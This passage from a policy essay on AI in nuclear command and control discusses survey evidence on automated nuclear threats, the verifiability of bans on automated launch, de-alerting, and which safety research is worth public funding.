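| Estimated chance that Russia carries out its threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change: about 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

The public took automated threats more seriously in both surveys, so that finding is fairly solid. The evidence that these threats change what people want to do is less consistent. In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of the others. But between 42% and 47% of participants still supported defying Putin.

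It is puzzling that the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain of their estimates, or thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters. MPs who saw both versions might also have guessed what the researchers were comparing, although earlier studies generally support this design. The difference of nine percentage points represents only about ten of the 117 MPs.

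A real government would find blackmail harder than the fictional Putin did, because its rivals would suspect a bluff, whereas the survey told respondents that the machine was on. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think most leaders are unlikely to automate. The experiment is reasonable evidence that automation could add some pressure in one kind of crisis. Whether any state would accept the danger to itself in exchange for that pressure is a matter of judgment.

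If some states are tempted to rely on AI in nuclear command and control, better reliability could strengthen that temptation by reducing their fear of an accident. Research alone would then make the problem worse, so legal limits are most needed alongside research in this case.

### Limits that bind only the honest

Schwartz and Horowitz want a multilateral ban on automated launch, although they accept that compliance may be impossible to verify. The European Leadership Network (2025) notes that not every nuclear-weapon state has promised to keep humans in control, and that there would be no simple way to check such promises even if all did. A dishonest state could sign, cheat and gain an advantage over those that complied.

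Schwartz and Horowitz reply that states have more to lose by cheating if they have made a public commitment, especially if each has also written it into domestic law. They suggest that governments threaten sanctions against anyone caught building an automated system. Those threats might deter a state that trades heavily with the governments making them, but they would do less to deter Russia or North Korea, which are already under heavy sanctions.

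A stronger reply is that honest states benefit from their own restraint. If the United States keeps people in charge of its launches, it lowers the chance of an accidental American launch whatever Russia does. In the calculation above, keeping people in charge made such an accident 100 times rarer. The United States gives up modest leverage and some insurance against a strike on its leaders, which it can replace in other ways.

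That reply works better for launch than for limits on warning or planning tools, where a state might believe its rival was cheating to gain speed. Fujimoto and Benz also acknowledge critics who say that inspections can expose weaknesses, that arms control can upset a balance of power that keeps the peace, and that it cannot change conflicting interests. They answer that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, but a remedy can fail however urgent the risk is. Inspections that reveal little would address the first objection, but only research can show whether they are possible. Technical results cannot settle the other two objections, which are political.

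### Changing the war plan instead

A state that does not plan to launch on warning can wait out a false alarm, so changing the war plan might improve safety more than better software would. The Rome appeal and Kimball both ask states to move away from prompt launches. Kimball also wants them to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Singer wants arms control to start with hypersonic weapons, which he says can cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes.

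In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin proposes de-alerting (making weapons take longer to launch), tested hotlines, and notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. States could begin with voluntary measures while treaty talks continue.

The objection is largely correct about false alarms. Ending launch on warning would almost certainly make a government safer than improving its warning software would. But it would not help much if a language model misread an enemy's intentions over several days and steered officials towards striking first. A research funder also cannot change the war plan.

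Extra time also helps only if people can use it. Gryazin writes that decision-makers must know when AI produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. A new war plan can give them the time, but experiments are needed to find out whether a tired crew can tell a good AI assessment from a bad one.

### Research that is useful even to those who reject AI

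Funders can identify the safer investments by asking whether a government that had decided never to use the AI would still want the results. The answers below are judgments.

| Research | Value to a government that refuses the AI | Value to a government that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures, with reconstructed false alarms and friendly attacks | Gives it reasons to refuse and to urge rivals to do the same | Exposes faults before the system enters service |
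| Trials of crews who receive wrong advice | Shows how much time and evidence human control requires | Guides training, staffing and displays |
| Verification of launch controls | Helps it check a rival's promise | Helps it prove that people still control launches |
| Explaining a model's output | Small, unless it wants to know when a moratorium could end | Helps engineers trace errors |
| Faster data fusion and more accurate detection | Very small | Makes the system more attractive to deploy |

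The research in the first three rows deserves public money under nearly every view in this debate. Supporters of a moratorium need failure tests to score models. Lowther and McGiffin would need the same tests to show that their system could work. Sceptics could use crew trials to find out whether AI misleads people as much as they fear. Fail-safe reviews would draw on all three, and Gryazin wants states to repeat those reviews as the technology changes.

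Some of this work has begun on the policy side. The Arms Control Association is preparing a list of specific options for AI safety in nuclear operations with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, as part of its *Firebreaks* project.

Faster data fusion and better detection may still be worth buying, because fewer false alarms would be a benefit. But they should compete for money in the procurement budget, where commanders who want them can argue for them. Funding them from a safety budget would use that money to speed up adoption.

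Even verification research could be misused, and its supporters should plan for that. A method that proves which program controls a launch could show that two people must approve the launch, or that no one has to. A state could use the second kind of proof to make its threats credible when blackmailing its neighbours. The need for secrecy would discourage this, since the state would have to let rivals examine part of its launch system. Researchers could reduce the risk further by building equipment that certifies only that no order can pass without human action, with no general means of showing what else the software does.
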